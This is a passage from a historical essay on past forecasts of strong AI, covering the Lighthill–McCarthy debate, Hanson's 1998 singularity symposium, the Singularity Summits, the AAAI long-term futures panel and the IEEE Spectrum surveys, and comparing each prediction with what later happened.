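Lighthill thought that faster computers would not rescue programs that searched through combinations, because the number of combinations grows so quickly with each step ahead. In chess, a computer that checked a million lines a second would need 26 days to look eight half-moves ahead and 87 years to look ten ahead. A computer a thousand times faster could look only about two half-moves further in the same time.

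John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop and by then at Stanford, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, published in 1974. He wrote that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that the word "heuristic" usually means a device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

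The last column of the table shows how much such a device can help. Suppose a chess program has found a move that keeps the game level. It then tries a second move and sees that one reply would win its queen for nothing. It can reject the second move without checking the other replies, because that reply already makes the move worse than the first. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, always leads to as good a move as the full search. McCarthy was one of several people who proposed it in the 1950s. It saves the most work when the program tries the best moves first, which heuristics can help it do. In that case the computer that needed 26 days would need three seconds.

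Pruning at best doubles the depth a program can search. Searching a whole chess game of 80 half-moves would still require examining about 10⁶² lines. Lighthill and McCarthy agreed that this combinatorial explosion existed but disagreed about whether it was a reason to give up on general methods.

Chess has since given some support to both Lighthill and McCarthy. Lighthill wrote that the best programs played like experienced amateurs, and that their intelligence came from the people who had written the formula for judging positions. McCarthy replied that programs mostly lost because they looked at the wrong moves, and he expected master-level play to require recognising patterns, which he called "chess ideas". Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching up to 200 million positions a second, with a formula that human experts had helped to write, which fits Lighthill's description better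 than McCarthy's. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. It still faced the combinatorial explosion of possible moves, but it had learned for itself which ones deserved attention, and it beat one of the strongest conventional programs while searching about a thousandth as many positions a second.

Lighthill greatly admired a program by Terry Winograd at MIT, later known as SHRDLU, that could discuss coloured blocks on a table-top in ordinary English. The program needed a large computer and conversed slowly even on this small subject, so he predicted that the combinatorial explosion would "violently" oppose any attempt to extend the method to a much wider one. He was right about that method, and nobody extended SHRDLU to general conversation. But today's language models avoid the obstacle because they do not search through combinations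 of hand-written facts.

### The debate at the Royal Institution

In 1973 the BBC filmed Lighthill defending his conclusions at the Royal Institution in London. The programme was listed as *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. He debated McCarthy, Michie and Richard Gregory, a psychologist at Bristol who had worked with Michie in Edinburgh until 1970. The chemist Sir George Porter chaired the debate.

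Lighthill spoke from a raised platform while his opponents sat below him, and *How to fail and be successful* (Di Tomaso, 2021) compares the programme to a courtroom drama. Di Tomaso thinks the defence was weak and that only McCarthy maintained that researchers could achieve machine intelligence within a manageable time. McCarthy was more cautious in his notes for the event, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), where he planned to say that making machines as intelligent as humans "may take a long time" and to ask why anyone should call the field a failure after 25 years.

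McCarthy gave no date for strong AI. His main argument was that Lighthill had left out the real purpose of AI, which was to study how problems can be solved, regardless of whether the results were useful or brains worked the same way. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is a person or a computer. On this view, a chess program is worth writing for the same reason that geneticists study fruit flies rather than elephants.

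This is a good answer to whether the research deserved support, but it is less useful for predicting when strong AI will arrive, because researchers can ask excellent questions and still be a century away from answering them.

Lighthill and McCarthy also argued about automatic landing. Lighthill pointed out that engineers had used ordinary control technology to build a landing system that performed better than human pilots. The authorities had demanded a failure rate below one in ten million. McCarthy answered that the system had radio signals to guide it and a straight runway that was certain to be clear. He said that landing on a dirt strip with cows and potholes would require AI, as would driving on ordinary roads, which he thought even harder. He wrote that AI was "not nearly ready" for that. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and its cars rely heavily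 on machine learning, so McCarthy was right that driving would need AI and that AI was far from ready at the time.

Lighthill had also tentatively suggested that men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth. McCarthy wrote in his notes that it might be more useful to psychoanalyse the decision to have an expert on fluids judge AI.

McCarthy also complained that too many researchers in his own field got a computer to do something new and published the result without explaining how the program worked or what they had learned from it. He criticised people who invented a general scheme for intelligence and then predicted what computers would achieve with it by a certain date. One of his examples was Newell and Simon's program, the General Problem Solver. He thought someone would probably find an adequate scheme eventually, but he wanted inventors to be more guarded until then.

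McCarthy had himself bet David Levy £250 that a computer would play better than amateur chess by 1978. Levy was a Scottish chess master whom Lighthill had also consulted for the report. For McCarthy to win, a program had to beat Levy in a match. In 1978 Levy beat the best program available, Chess 4.7, though he lost one of the games.

### How Lighthill's own forecasts turned out

Lighthill's main prediction for the 25 years to 1997 was that AI would split up. Its successful parts would join the fields that used them, such as engineering and psychology, while robot building would lose prestige and then funding. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers in vision, speech and robotics increasingly worked apart, with their own conferences and methods. In a 1986 interview, Lighthill said that AI had developed very much as he had forecast. The fields have since moved back together, because the same kinds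 of neural network now handle text, images and speech.

His judgement of particular technologies was worse. He said reading handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s American banks were using neural networks to read the amounts on cheques. He also said the money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wholly wasted. According to Di Tomaso, statistical methods that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed for speech in the same decade were still part of voice assistants in 2021. Software that could take dictation at normal speaking speed went on sale in 1997, the last year of his forecast.

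Lighthill also doubted that machine translation would ever be versatile enough to sell, because a program seemed to need detailed knowledge of whatever the text was about. Engineers later avoided this need by training programs on large collections of translated documents. Much of his report rests on the same generalisation, that programs work only when people put a lot of specialised knowledge into them. This described AI well from 1972 through the 1980s, when companies sold "expert systems" built from specialists' rules, but it stopped being true once programs could learn from large amounts of data. Lighthill was right that the general methods of his time would not work, but he could infer little from this about methods nobody had tried at scale.

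### The effect on funding

The report contained no costed recommendations, and Lighthill left the decisions to the council. Even so, Bushell (2025) writes in *Brain boxes* that funding for basic AI research in Britain "dried up quickly". The council published the report alongside responses it had invited from other scientists. Michie defended the Edinburgh work and asked for better computers. His colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins took Lighthill's side, because he valued AI mainly as a way to understand the mind. He coined the term "cognitive science" in his response.

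Di Tomaso writes that AI research disappeared from most British universities, with Edinburgh and Essex as the exceptions. Sussex was another, since Bushell describes important work on computer vision that Longuet-Higgins did there. In a 1982 letter quoted by Agar, Lighthill claimed that his report had even helped Edinburgh by allowing the university to reorganise its AI research and move Michie "to the sidelines". That year the computer scientist Roger Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer advised the council to strengthen Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Substantial government money returned in 1983 with the Alvey Programme for computing research.

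The British cuts that followed the Lighthill report alone can explain very little of the worldwide delay in reaching strong AI, because most AI research was American. People often blame the report for the whole first AI winter, and Di Tomaso links it to cuts in the United States, where the defence research agency DARPA ended a speech project at Carnegie Mellon that cost three million dollars a year. But Congress had been pressing the Pentagon since 1969 to pay only for research with a clear military use, so American funders had their own reasons to make cuts. Lighthill also predicted that robot research would lose its funding, a prediction that is hard to score because his report helped to bring that about.

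### Hanson's symposium on the singularity, 1998

By the late 1990s the argument had moved from whether general AI was possible to what would happen after it arrived. The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about Vinge's singularity were too unfocused to test the idea properly. In 1998 he invited 34 people to write comments on it, including Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec, I. J. Good and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Thirteen did, and according to Hanson, Vinge responded to them in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. From 6 to 20 September anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians email list, whose members hoped that technology would greatly extend human life and abilities.

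Hanson asked about the concept but not for a date. Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, objected that a "simple resistive term" can remove any singularity. He was comparing Vinge's idea with equations in physics that go to infinity because they leave out friction.

Suppose technology starts at level 1 and grows at a rate of *x*², where *x* is its current level. It reaches infinity after one unit of time. If a small resistance reduces the rate to *x*² − 0.01*x*³, the curve is nearly identical at first, but it levels off as it nears 100 and never passes it. Someone living through the early part could not easily tell which curve they were on.

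Benford expected resistance from breakdowns, power failures and the envy of everyone left behind. He thought that most of humanity would take no part in a singularity, and that the few who did would still depend on the rest for physical necessities. Vinge had already addressed deliberate resistance in his 1993 paper. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. Such competition makes a voluntary halt less likely, but it does not prevent breakdowns or bottlenecks. Benford's objection is also incomplete, because he gave no reason to think that the resistance would be large. Even if growth levelled off at a hundred times the present level, the world would have changed beyond recognition.

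David Brin, another science-fiction writer with a background in physics, compared the singularity with earlier hopes that knowledge would lift people to a higher state, including Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power "too cheap to meter" and the space colonies that enthusiasts planned in the 1970s. This history is a reason for suspicion, though it cannot show that any particular forecast is wrong. Brin himself thought a singularity highly likely, because weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that humanity would need a rapid increase in wisdom to survive. He found the alternative "too awful to accept", but wanting a singularity for this reason does not make one more probable.

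The Australian writer Damien Broderick was also uneasy about the resemblance to religious prophecy, particularly so close to the year 2000. He said that a number of scientists expected a singularity around 2050, or 2020 at the earliest, and that none would happen within ten years. He was right about the ten years, and no singularity had happened by the end of 2020 either.

Broderick reported that Anders Sandberg, a Swedish writer on the future of technology, had distinguished three meanings of "singularity". It can mean the transformation of humans into something completely different, the point at which progress stops speeding up and begins to level off, or a horizon beyond which people cannot predict events. Sandberg thought the first meaning was the most dangerous, because people treated it as destiny and stopped asking questions.

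The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly divided the idea of the singularity into very fast technological progress, the creation of superintelligence, and unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe in all three. Bostrom pointed out that they need not occur together, and he argued against unpredictability. If nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, he argued, nobody would have a reason to try to make it turn out well. He thought some predictions were possible. For example, a superintelligence would have whatever values its makers gave it, so someone who knew the makers' values could predict roughly what it would do.

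Bostrom was attacking the strict view that nothing can be said about minds after the singularity. Vinge had never held that view, and his 1993 paper speculated that such minds might copy and merge parts of themselves.

Bostrom allowed, as an exception to his argument, that the makers of a superintelligence might give it the wrong values by mistake. As an example of strange values, he imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, and said it was hard to see why anyone would choose to build it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he treated such mistakes about values as the central danger.

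He also expected that once computers were powerful enough, methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms could produce human-level AI fairly quickly, perhaps within a few years, though he said there was no way to be sure. He thought older, rule-based AI was less likely to get there. Neural networks turned out to be the most productive of these methods. Whether "a few years" was right depends on how much computing power counts as enough, and estimates of that differ enormously.

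### The Stanford symposium, April 2000

On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a public symposium at Stanford called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Between 700 and 800 people came, according to an attendee's account of the same title (The Integrity Papers, 2000). The other eight panel members were Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, the astronomer Frank Drake, and two pioneers of programs that improve by a kind of evolution, John Holland and John Koza.

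Hofstadter admitted at the start that he had stacked the panel with people who already assumed that machines could come to have something like minds, because he did not want another debate about whether they could be conscious. The panel therefore included nobody who thought machine intelligence impossible, as John Searle or Hubert Dreyfus might have argued, and its agreement on that point is not evidence that machine intelligence is possible. The panel can still show which reasons well-informed people found convincing, and where people who shared that assumption disagreed.

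The speakers disagreed about how long strong AI would take. Kurzweil and Moravec both expected it to take decades. Kurzweil, who dated the passing of the Turing test to 2029 and the singularity to 2045, expected engineers to build it by studying the brain and copying how it works. He told the audience that cautious predictions about technology had always fallen short. Moravec based his forecast on the growth of computing power, which he compared with the nervous systems of animals, and on a growing market for robots.

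Holland and Koza expected a much longer wait. The Integrity Papers, in an attendee's account, describes Holland as friendly to both extremes but convinced by neither. He thought that AI had reached something of an impasse and needed a new idea before talk of spiritual machines made sense. The account connects Koza with a different difficulty, that a complex system organises information at several levels at once and no single set of rules governs them all. If so, a faster computer is not enough, because the designer still has to find out how the levels work together. The attendee was partly interpreting Holland's manner and also muddled Moravec's figures for computer speed, so these are impressions rather than careful statements of either man's position.

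Holland's impasse ended, but it is debatable whether a new idea ended it. The neural networks that took over the field after 2012 used a training method from the 1980s with far more data and computing power. This supports Kurzweil and Moravec. But the design behind today's language models dates from 2017, and nobody on the panel described anything like it.

Joy instead disagreed with the enthusiasts about safety. He had just published an article in *Wired* warning that robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could reproduce themselves and escape control. His alarm made sense only if Kurzweil and Moravec were roughly right about the speed of progress. Kurzweil mocked him with an invented press release in which Joy gave up developing software and hardware, but Kurzweil conceded near the end that completely unrestrained development would be naive. Moravec thought the chance of stopping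 these technologies was "essentially zero", because any company that made a process slightly better would grow at its competitors' expense. This resembled Vinge's argument about competition and was open to the same reply.

### Moravec's timetable for robots

Moravec gave the most detailed forecast of the day, beginning with how slow progress had been. In 1979, a robot cart at Stanford took about five hours to cross thirty metres of a cluttered room. By 2000, research robots using flat maps could travel along corridors for about a day before getting lost or stuck. He estimated that three-dimensional maps would extend this to months, making the robots good enough to sell.

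He then described a series of products, each of which would pay for developing the next. Factory vehicles would come first, then a vacuum cleaner, then a "universal robot" that could do many simple chores by running a different program for each. He compared the first generation of universal robots with a lizard and the second, about ten years later, with a mouse. He estimated that the whole development would take thirty or forty years. The last two dates in the table are based on the assumption that the later generations would also be ten years apart.

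| Moravec's forecast in 2000 | Date | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory vehicles find their way with three-dimensional maps | By 2005 | Late. Moravec co-founded a company, Seegrid, in 2003 to develop such vehicles, and it later sold them. |
| A vacuum cleaner maps the house, recharges itself and empties its own dust | Before 2010 | Late. The Roomba of 2002 had no map, and the first Roomba to do all three came out in 2018. |
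| A universal robot with arms does simple household chores | As soon as 2010 | Missed. |
| The robot learns from good and bad results | About 2020 | Missed as a household machine, though learning robots existed in laboratories. |
| It rehearses actions in a model of the world and can hold a simple conversation | About 2030 | Open. |
| It also reasons about abstract matters | About 2040 | Open for robots. Software without a body already does it. |

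His forecast of the vacuum cleaner was good, though a machine with all the features he described arrived about eight years later than he predicted. His forecast of a universal robot was much worse. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a humanoid household robot, but planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it had not learned. In his mid-2026 review Brooks still knew of no reliable robot helper for elderly people.

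Moravec expected sales of simple robots to fund the development of cleverer ones. Millions of people did buy robot vacuum cleaners, but going from those to robots with useful arms was much harder than he thought. A vacuum cleaner only has to avoid objects, while a robot that tidies a kitchen has to pick up glasses, cutlery and wet cloths without breaking or dropping them.

Moravec also got the order of progress wrong. In his plan, abstract reasoning came last, because a robot would build it on top of a working model of the physical world. His third-generation robot would be able to chat about its plans for the day but would understand nothing outside the house. In fact, language models could discuss history and write programs before any robot could be trusted to clear a table, and in November 2026 one of them helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. Moravec was already well known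 for observing that reasoning is easier for machines than seeing and moving, yet he had planned for robots to gain abilities in the order that animals evolved them.

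## Singularity panels from 2006 to 2019

In May 2006, six years after the symposium on spiritual robots, Ray Kurzweil and Douglas Hofstadter returned to Stanford to discuss much the same question at the first Singularity Summit. The Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, founded the series with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. Computerwoche reported that Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program helped to host the first summit. The institute held one every year until 2012, in the San Francisco area or New York, typically with about 25 speakers over two days.

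The institute thought superintelligence was likely and dangerous, and many of its speakers agreed at least that it was likely. But it also invited sceptics, some of whom explained why they thought strong AI was still a long way off.

### Sceptics at the Singularity Summits

Hofstadter called his 2006 talk "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario", according to the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. An attendee's account, *Is the singularity near?* (2006), praises his call for a much more rigorous discussion. Sebastian Thrun, head of Stanford's AI laboratory, hardly mentioned the singularity. He described Stanley, the driverless car with which his team had won a 212-kilometre desert race in 2005, as an example of the state of the art. The attendee thought that most of the day had been about what AI might become, and that it had included little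 science.

In the main talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit, Rodney Brooks argued that the singularity would be a period, not an event (Corwin, 2007, *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*). He thought AI was about as likely to emerge by accident as a 747 was to appear in someone's back yard. He also said people might not be clever enough to build a general intelligence. Both remarks assume that engineers must understand an ability before they can build it. Language models have weakened that assumption, because researchers trained them to predict text and then found that they could also translate and write programs.

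Brooks was happy to extend exponential trends, though. According to Lamis (2007), in *Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, he gave a formula for how much a 400-dollar iPod, Apple's music player, would hold:

capacity = 10 gigabytes × 2^(year − 2003)

This extrapolation gives 160 gigabytes for 2007, the capacity of the largest iPod Apple had announced that week. For 2013 it gives 10,240 gigabytes, enough by Brooks's reckoning for the contents of the Library of Congress. The largest iPod on sale in 2013 still held 160 gigabytes. Disks had kept improving, but customers had moved to phones and streaming and no longer wanted a music player with more storage. A trend can end because people stop needing more of something, even if engineers could continue it.

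Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, questioned at the same summit whether the world was speeding up at all. According to the magazine Reason (2007), he said that global GDP had grown by a steady 1.6 per cent a year over the past century and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. (The figure fits output per person better than total output, which grew faster.) Kurzweil answered that his forecasts were mainly about information technology, and that GDP misses improvements in quality. For example, an Apple II with 48 kilobytes of memory cost 2,275 dollars in 1977, while a new iMac, a vastly better computer, cost 1,149.

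Kurzweil was right about the computers, but this doesn't fully answer Norvig. If information technology can improve enormously while the rest of the economy grows at its usual pace, faster computers alone are not a sign that a singularity is close. But steady GDP growth is only weak evidence that strong AI is far away, since machines could reach human level before companies reorganised their work around them.

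Other speakers in 2007 expected a long but finite wait. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, the sociologist James Hughes (2007) called greater-than-human machine minds "very likely in the coming fifty years", that is, by 2057. Vinge himself had lectured that year on what would follow if the singularity never happened, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*.

At the 2008 summit in San Jose, Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, spoke about the "countdown" to the singularity. *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008), by an audience member, concluded that businesses could no longer dismiss the idea, but treated whether a singularity would happen as a slightly different question. In 2009 more than 800 people came to the summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498, according to Myers (2009) in *Machine Intelligence*. Kurzweil still predicted 2029, while others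 estimated 40 to 100 years.

The later summits affected AI more directly through their connection to DeepMind than through the arguments made on stage. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded the company, and Thiel became one of its first investors. Several sceptics spoke at the institute's last summit, in 2012, including Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Stuart Armstrong also presented his collection of predictions that gave a date.

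### Kurzweil and Gelernter at MIT

On 30 November 2006, seventy years after Turing's paper on computable numbers, Kurzweil debated David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, at an event marking the anniversary. Brooks moderated. They debated whether people could build conscious superintelligent machines or only superintelligent zombies. Either answer implied that superintelligent machines of some kind were possible.

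Gelernter thought researchers would not build even the zombies unless they changed their approach. In *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006), a transcript of the event, he describes human thought as a range that starts with focused analysis. As attention loosens, people rely more on analogy and emotion, until they drift into free association and fall asleep. He thought software could probably imitate the whole range, "but only if we try", and he was fairly sure researchers were not trying.

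If Gelernter was right, researchers had been slow to reach strong AI because they were copying only the analytical end of the range. But language models became good at analogy and loose association without anyone trying to model that range, and for years they were worse at careful multi-step reasoning.

Kurzweil argued that people saw so little progress because, when something doubles every year, most of the growth comes at the end. He said that halfway through the Human Genome Project, scientists had done only 1 per cent of the work, and critics thought the project was failing. But 1 per cent is only seven doublings from completion, and the project finished on time. He thought brain research was at a similar stage. Scientists had modelled about twenty of the brain's several hundred regions, and he expected them to have working simulations of all of them within twenty years.

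That deadline is the end of 2026, and neuroscientists are far from meeting it. In 2024 they published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 86 billion. The comparison with the genome failed because sequencing was a single well-defined task that machines could do faster every year, whereas modelling a brain region also requires working out what the region does.

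Kurzweil also argued that the brain was simple enough to copy. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes, much of it repetition, and he estimated that compression would reduce it to between 30 and 50 million bytes, a level of complexity he said people could manage. But a genome guides the brain's growth over years inside a living body rather than describing the finished brain, and a short set of instructions can produce something that is very hard to understand.

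Kurzweil claimed that AI researchers were coming round to his view. He recalled that the consensus around the time of the Stanford symposium was "hundreds of years". He then reported a consensus of fifty years from an instant poll on when a machine would pass the Turing test, taken in 2006 at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop. Müller and Bostrom later published the answers to a broader question from that conference, about when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41 per cent said it would take more than fifty years, and another 41 per cent said it would never happen. Even Kurzweil's figure was no shorter than the median in Michie's 1973 survey, so it is poor evidence that researchers had become more optimistic.

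Much of the evening was about consciousness. Gelernter said that a person could carry out any program by hand, one instruction at a time, and he could not see why that would create a new conscious mind. Since a computer does logically the same thing, he argued, running software should not create one either. Kurzweil compared this with Searle's Chinese room and replied that the same reasoning would show that people are not conscious, since a neuron only shuffles chemicals. Gelernter answered that a mind, unlike a program, cannot be copied to another machine. Kurzweil called this a limitation of biology.

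Like Searle's argument, Gelernter's cannot explain a delay in strong AI, because he accepted that software might produce "powerful unconscious intelligence". According to MIT News, Brooks said after the debate that he "disagreed with both of them".

### The AAAI panel on long-term futures

The summits were open to anyone with a ticket, and many AI researchers stayed away. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired it. AAAI asked the members to separate myths from "potential realities" in public fears about AI. They discussed this by email and phone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the risks of genetic engineering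 in 1975.

In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", and about a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control over AI. They recommended telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable, but their interim report gives almost none of the reasons. Some members wanted more research just to define "intelligence explosion" better, so it is hard to see how the panel could be confident that one was improbable.

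Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists themselves described progress as "somewhat disappointing in its pace". This suggests that researchers who had watched machines improve slowly for decades had little reason to expect a sudden intelligence explosion.

About five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman told an audience that many AI researchers now thought progress was speeding up dramatically, mainly because machine perception was "starting to work" after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed methods for planning, searching and reasoning on the assumption that something else would tell the program what was around it, but nothing did. In Selman's view, even Stanley, the car that Thrun had presented in 2006, drove "blind", because it relied mostly on lasers to measure the ground ahead and could not recognise what was there.

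This is one of the few explanations of the delay from someone who had seen the obstacle overcome. Selman added that the breakthrough came from deep learning, which was a surprise because many researchers had given up on neural networks before computers were powerful enough for them. The panel's scepticism therefore summarised the field's past reasonably well but was a poor guide to the next five years.

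Selman still listed common sense as an open problem. His example was the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A person knows at once that "it" refers to the table, although nothing in the grammar shows this. Language models now handle most sentences of this kind.

AAAI returned to the subject in a report of March 2025. In its survey of 475 researchers, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence, according to Brookings. In December AAAI published a panel discussion on AGI as part of AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). By then the leading professional body was treating AGI as a normal topic for its members and no longer mainly as a popular misconception.

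### The answers in *IEEE Spectrum*, 2008 and 2017

*IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the largest professional association for electrical engineers, has twice asked well-known people about the future of machine intelligence. It first did so in June 2008, for a special report on the singularity. According to a count by the blog Biology in Science Fiction, only three of the ten scientists, engineers and investors who answered expected a singularity within seventy years: John Casti, who built computer models of social systems, and the entrepreneurs Eric Hahn and Jim Fruchterman.

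The others had different reasons for doubt. Hofstadter thought life and intelligence were far more complex than the enthusiasts believed, and did not expect a singularity in the next couple of centuries. Pinker saw no reason to expect one. He compared it with the domed cities and jet packs imagined in his childhood, and wrote that processing power was not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Gordon Moore, whose law about transistors many optimists relied on, admitted that he did not know why he was sceptical, but mentioned the gap between thinking and the things people do with their fingers and bodies.

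Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, expected machines more intelligent than humans, possibly soon, but ruled out a singularity. He argued that intelligence depends on experience and training, so a machine can't become vastly more intelligent just by redesigning itself. He added that exponential growth uses up limited matter, energy and time.

T. J. Rodgers, who ran a chip company, gave the weakest argument. He compared the singularity to extraterrestrial life, which he thought people would have noticed by now if it existed. Not having seen something might be a reason to doubt it if it should already have happened, but not if nobody has yet been able to build it, as was true of aeroplanes in 1900.

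The special report also contained longer essays. In its introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editor Glenn Zorpette thought that many believers were really hoping to escape death, and that they predicted the necessary advances for suspiciously convenient dates. This is close to the Maes–Garreau law, which the collected predictions do not support. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) called the story of the singularity "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong" and attacked the habit of extending trends.

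John Horgan, a science journalist who spoke at that year's summit, drew on neuroscience in *The Consciousness Conundrum* to argue that the brain is far too complex to copy soon. He began with an estimate enthusiasts used, that if the brain has a quadrillion connections and each handles ten signals a second, it does about 10 quadrillion operations a second, which supercomputers would exceed within a decade. But researchers did not know how the brain encodes information in those signals. The biologist Steven Rose also told him that cells probably compute in other ways that the estimate ignores.

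A Japanese supercomputer passed 10 quadrillion operations a second in 2011, and no strong AI followed. Either the estimate was too low, as Rose suspected, or the missing part was software, as Pinker's remark suggests. In the same issue, the biologist Gerry Rubin said that understanding the fruit fly's brain would take twenty years and would bring scientists a fifth of the way to understanding the human mind. At a steady pace, understanding the human mind would therefore take about a century. Rubin's timeline matters less than it seemed to in 2008, because the systems that have come closest to strong AI are not copies of the brain.

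The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed testing machines for consciousness by showing them a picture and asking for a concise description of what was happening in it. No program came close to passing at the time, and they called image understanding one of the great unsolved problems of AI. Systems that accept both pictures and text can now describe most ordinary scenes well. But Koch and Tononi's own theory implies that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, even if it passes the test.

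Brooks also contributed an essay, which listed four abilities that a general intelligence would need: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He wrote that achieving them would need fundamental breakthroughs and might take ten years or a hundred. He strongly suspected that true AI would not arrive before 2030. Machines have made great progress in object recognition and language, but are still well short of a six-year-old's dexterity. Their social understanding is hard to judge from conversation alone.

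Vinge, the last contributor in 2008, kept to his earlier deadline of 2030. He conceded that Brooks's suspicion that the brain does not really compute "could be a showstopper" if correct.

Nine years later, the magazine asked another group when computers would be as capable as the brain, and published their answers in *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017).

| Person | Answer in 2017 | Date implied |
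|---|---|---|
| Jürgen Schmidhuber, AI researcher | Soon | None given |
| Ray Kurzweil | By 2029 | 2029 |
| Nick Bostrom | A small number of decades is credible, with great uncertainty | None given |
| Gary Marcus, psychologist | Could still be 20 to 50 years | 2037 to 2067 |
| Martine Rothblatt, entrepreneur | In the 21st century | By 2100 |
| Robin Hanson | Within about a century by copying brains, otherwise two to four centuries | By about 2117, or 2217 to 2417 |
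| Rodney Brooks | Well over 100 years, maybe many hundred | After 2117 |

The predicted dates vary widely, but the panellists were not all answering the same question. Schmidhuber meant cheap hardware with the raw power of a brain. He noted that computing had become ten times cheaper every five years for 75 years, a million-billion-fold fall in price. Marcus meant machines that could read, understand and reason about new situations as fluently as people. Brooks changed the question to ask about machines "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans", which brings in Searle's sense of strong AI and makes a later date more natural.

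Brooks became more pessimistic between 2008 and 2017, even though deep learning transformed image recognition and speech in that time. In 2008 he said his four abilities might take only ten years, but by 2017 he expected human-level machines to take well over a hundred. He may have felt that other people were overreacting to deep learning's successes and stated his doubts more strongly in response. He was confident about some robots, though, and predicted that within twenty years most baby boomers would have robotic devices at home to help them stay independent.

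Hanson got his estimate of two to four centuries by asking experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had moved towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. People who know a narrow field well are probably better at judging its past than at guessing a date for all of AI. But the calculation only works if the pace stays the same, and progress in vision and language became much faster soon after Hanson began asking.

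Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson, gave no date but thought machines might not achieve caring, empathy and ingenuity for a long time. Bostrom expected hardware to match the brain before very long but thought progress in algorithms was harder to predict. His caution was justified, since Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the same month as these answers, and none of the respondents anticipated it.

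### Science-fiction conventions

Science-fiction writers had a professional interest in the delay. If Vinge was right, they could not write about the world more than a few decades ahead, because nobody could imagine it. A panel at the 2009 World Science Fiction Convention in Montreal was titled "The Singularity: Are We Getting Any Closer?"

The novelist Jo Walton answered that there had been "no real progress towards it", as io9's *Can You Still Write Science Fiction Set In The Future?* reported. She thought the mistake was to extend a trend without asking what kept it going. A hundred years earlier people could travel at 30 miles an hour, and fifty years earlier at 400, so by the same reasoning they should now be travelling at the speed of light. She was exaggerating, since that rate of growth would have given only about 5,300 miles an hour. But airliners in 2009 flew no faster than those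 of the 1960s, which supports her point.

Robert Charles Wilson compared belief in the singularity to dianetics, an idea from science fiction that some people had taken up "with religious fervor". He also asked how the singularity would work in Darfur, a region of Sudan then at war. Christopher Carson, another panelist, thought people mistook complicated gadgets for progress. In his view, a phone full of functions its owner never asked for showed only that someone in marketing had wanted them.

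Walton and Carson were describing the consumer technology of 2009. Phones were a bad measure of progress in AI, so annoying phones were not evidence against such progress. The singularity remained a topic at conventions. Vinge discussed it with the novelists Charles Stross, Alastair Reynolds and Karl Schroeder at Boskone, in Boston, in 2010, and with David Brin at Loscon, in Los Angeles, in 2012.

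### Two debates in 2019

In October 2019 a panel responded to a talk by Kurzweil at COSM, a technology conference. The Discovery Institute, best known for promoting intelligent design as an alternative to evolution, ran the centre behind the event. The main account of the discussion, *Is Ray Kurzweil’s Singularity Now Nearer — or Impossible?*, appeared on the institute's news site, which states a belief in "human exceptionalism". The article quotes three panelists, all critical of Kurzweil's claims.

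Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had served on the AAAI panel ten years earlier, warned that "if we extrapolate exponentials, we can be exponentially wrong." If a forecaster expects a quantity to double every year for twenty years but it doubles every two years, the forecast will be about a million times the starting value and the result about a thousand times. An error of a factor of two in the rate becomes an error of a factor of a thousand in the forecast. Errors also compound when people assume growth that is too slow, as recent forecasters of AI revenue and mathematics did.

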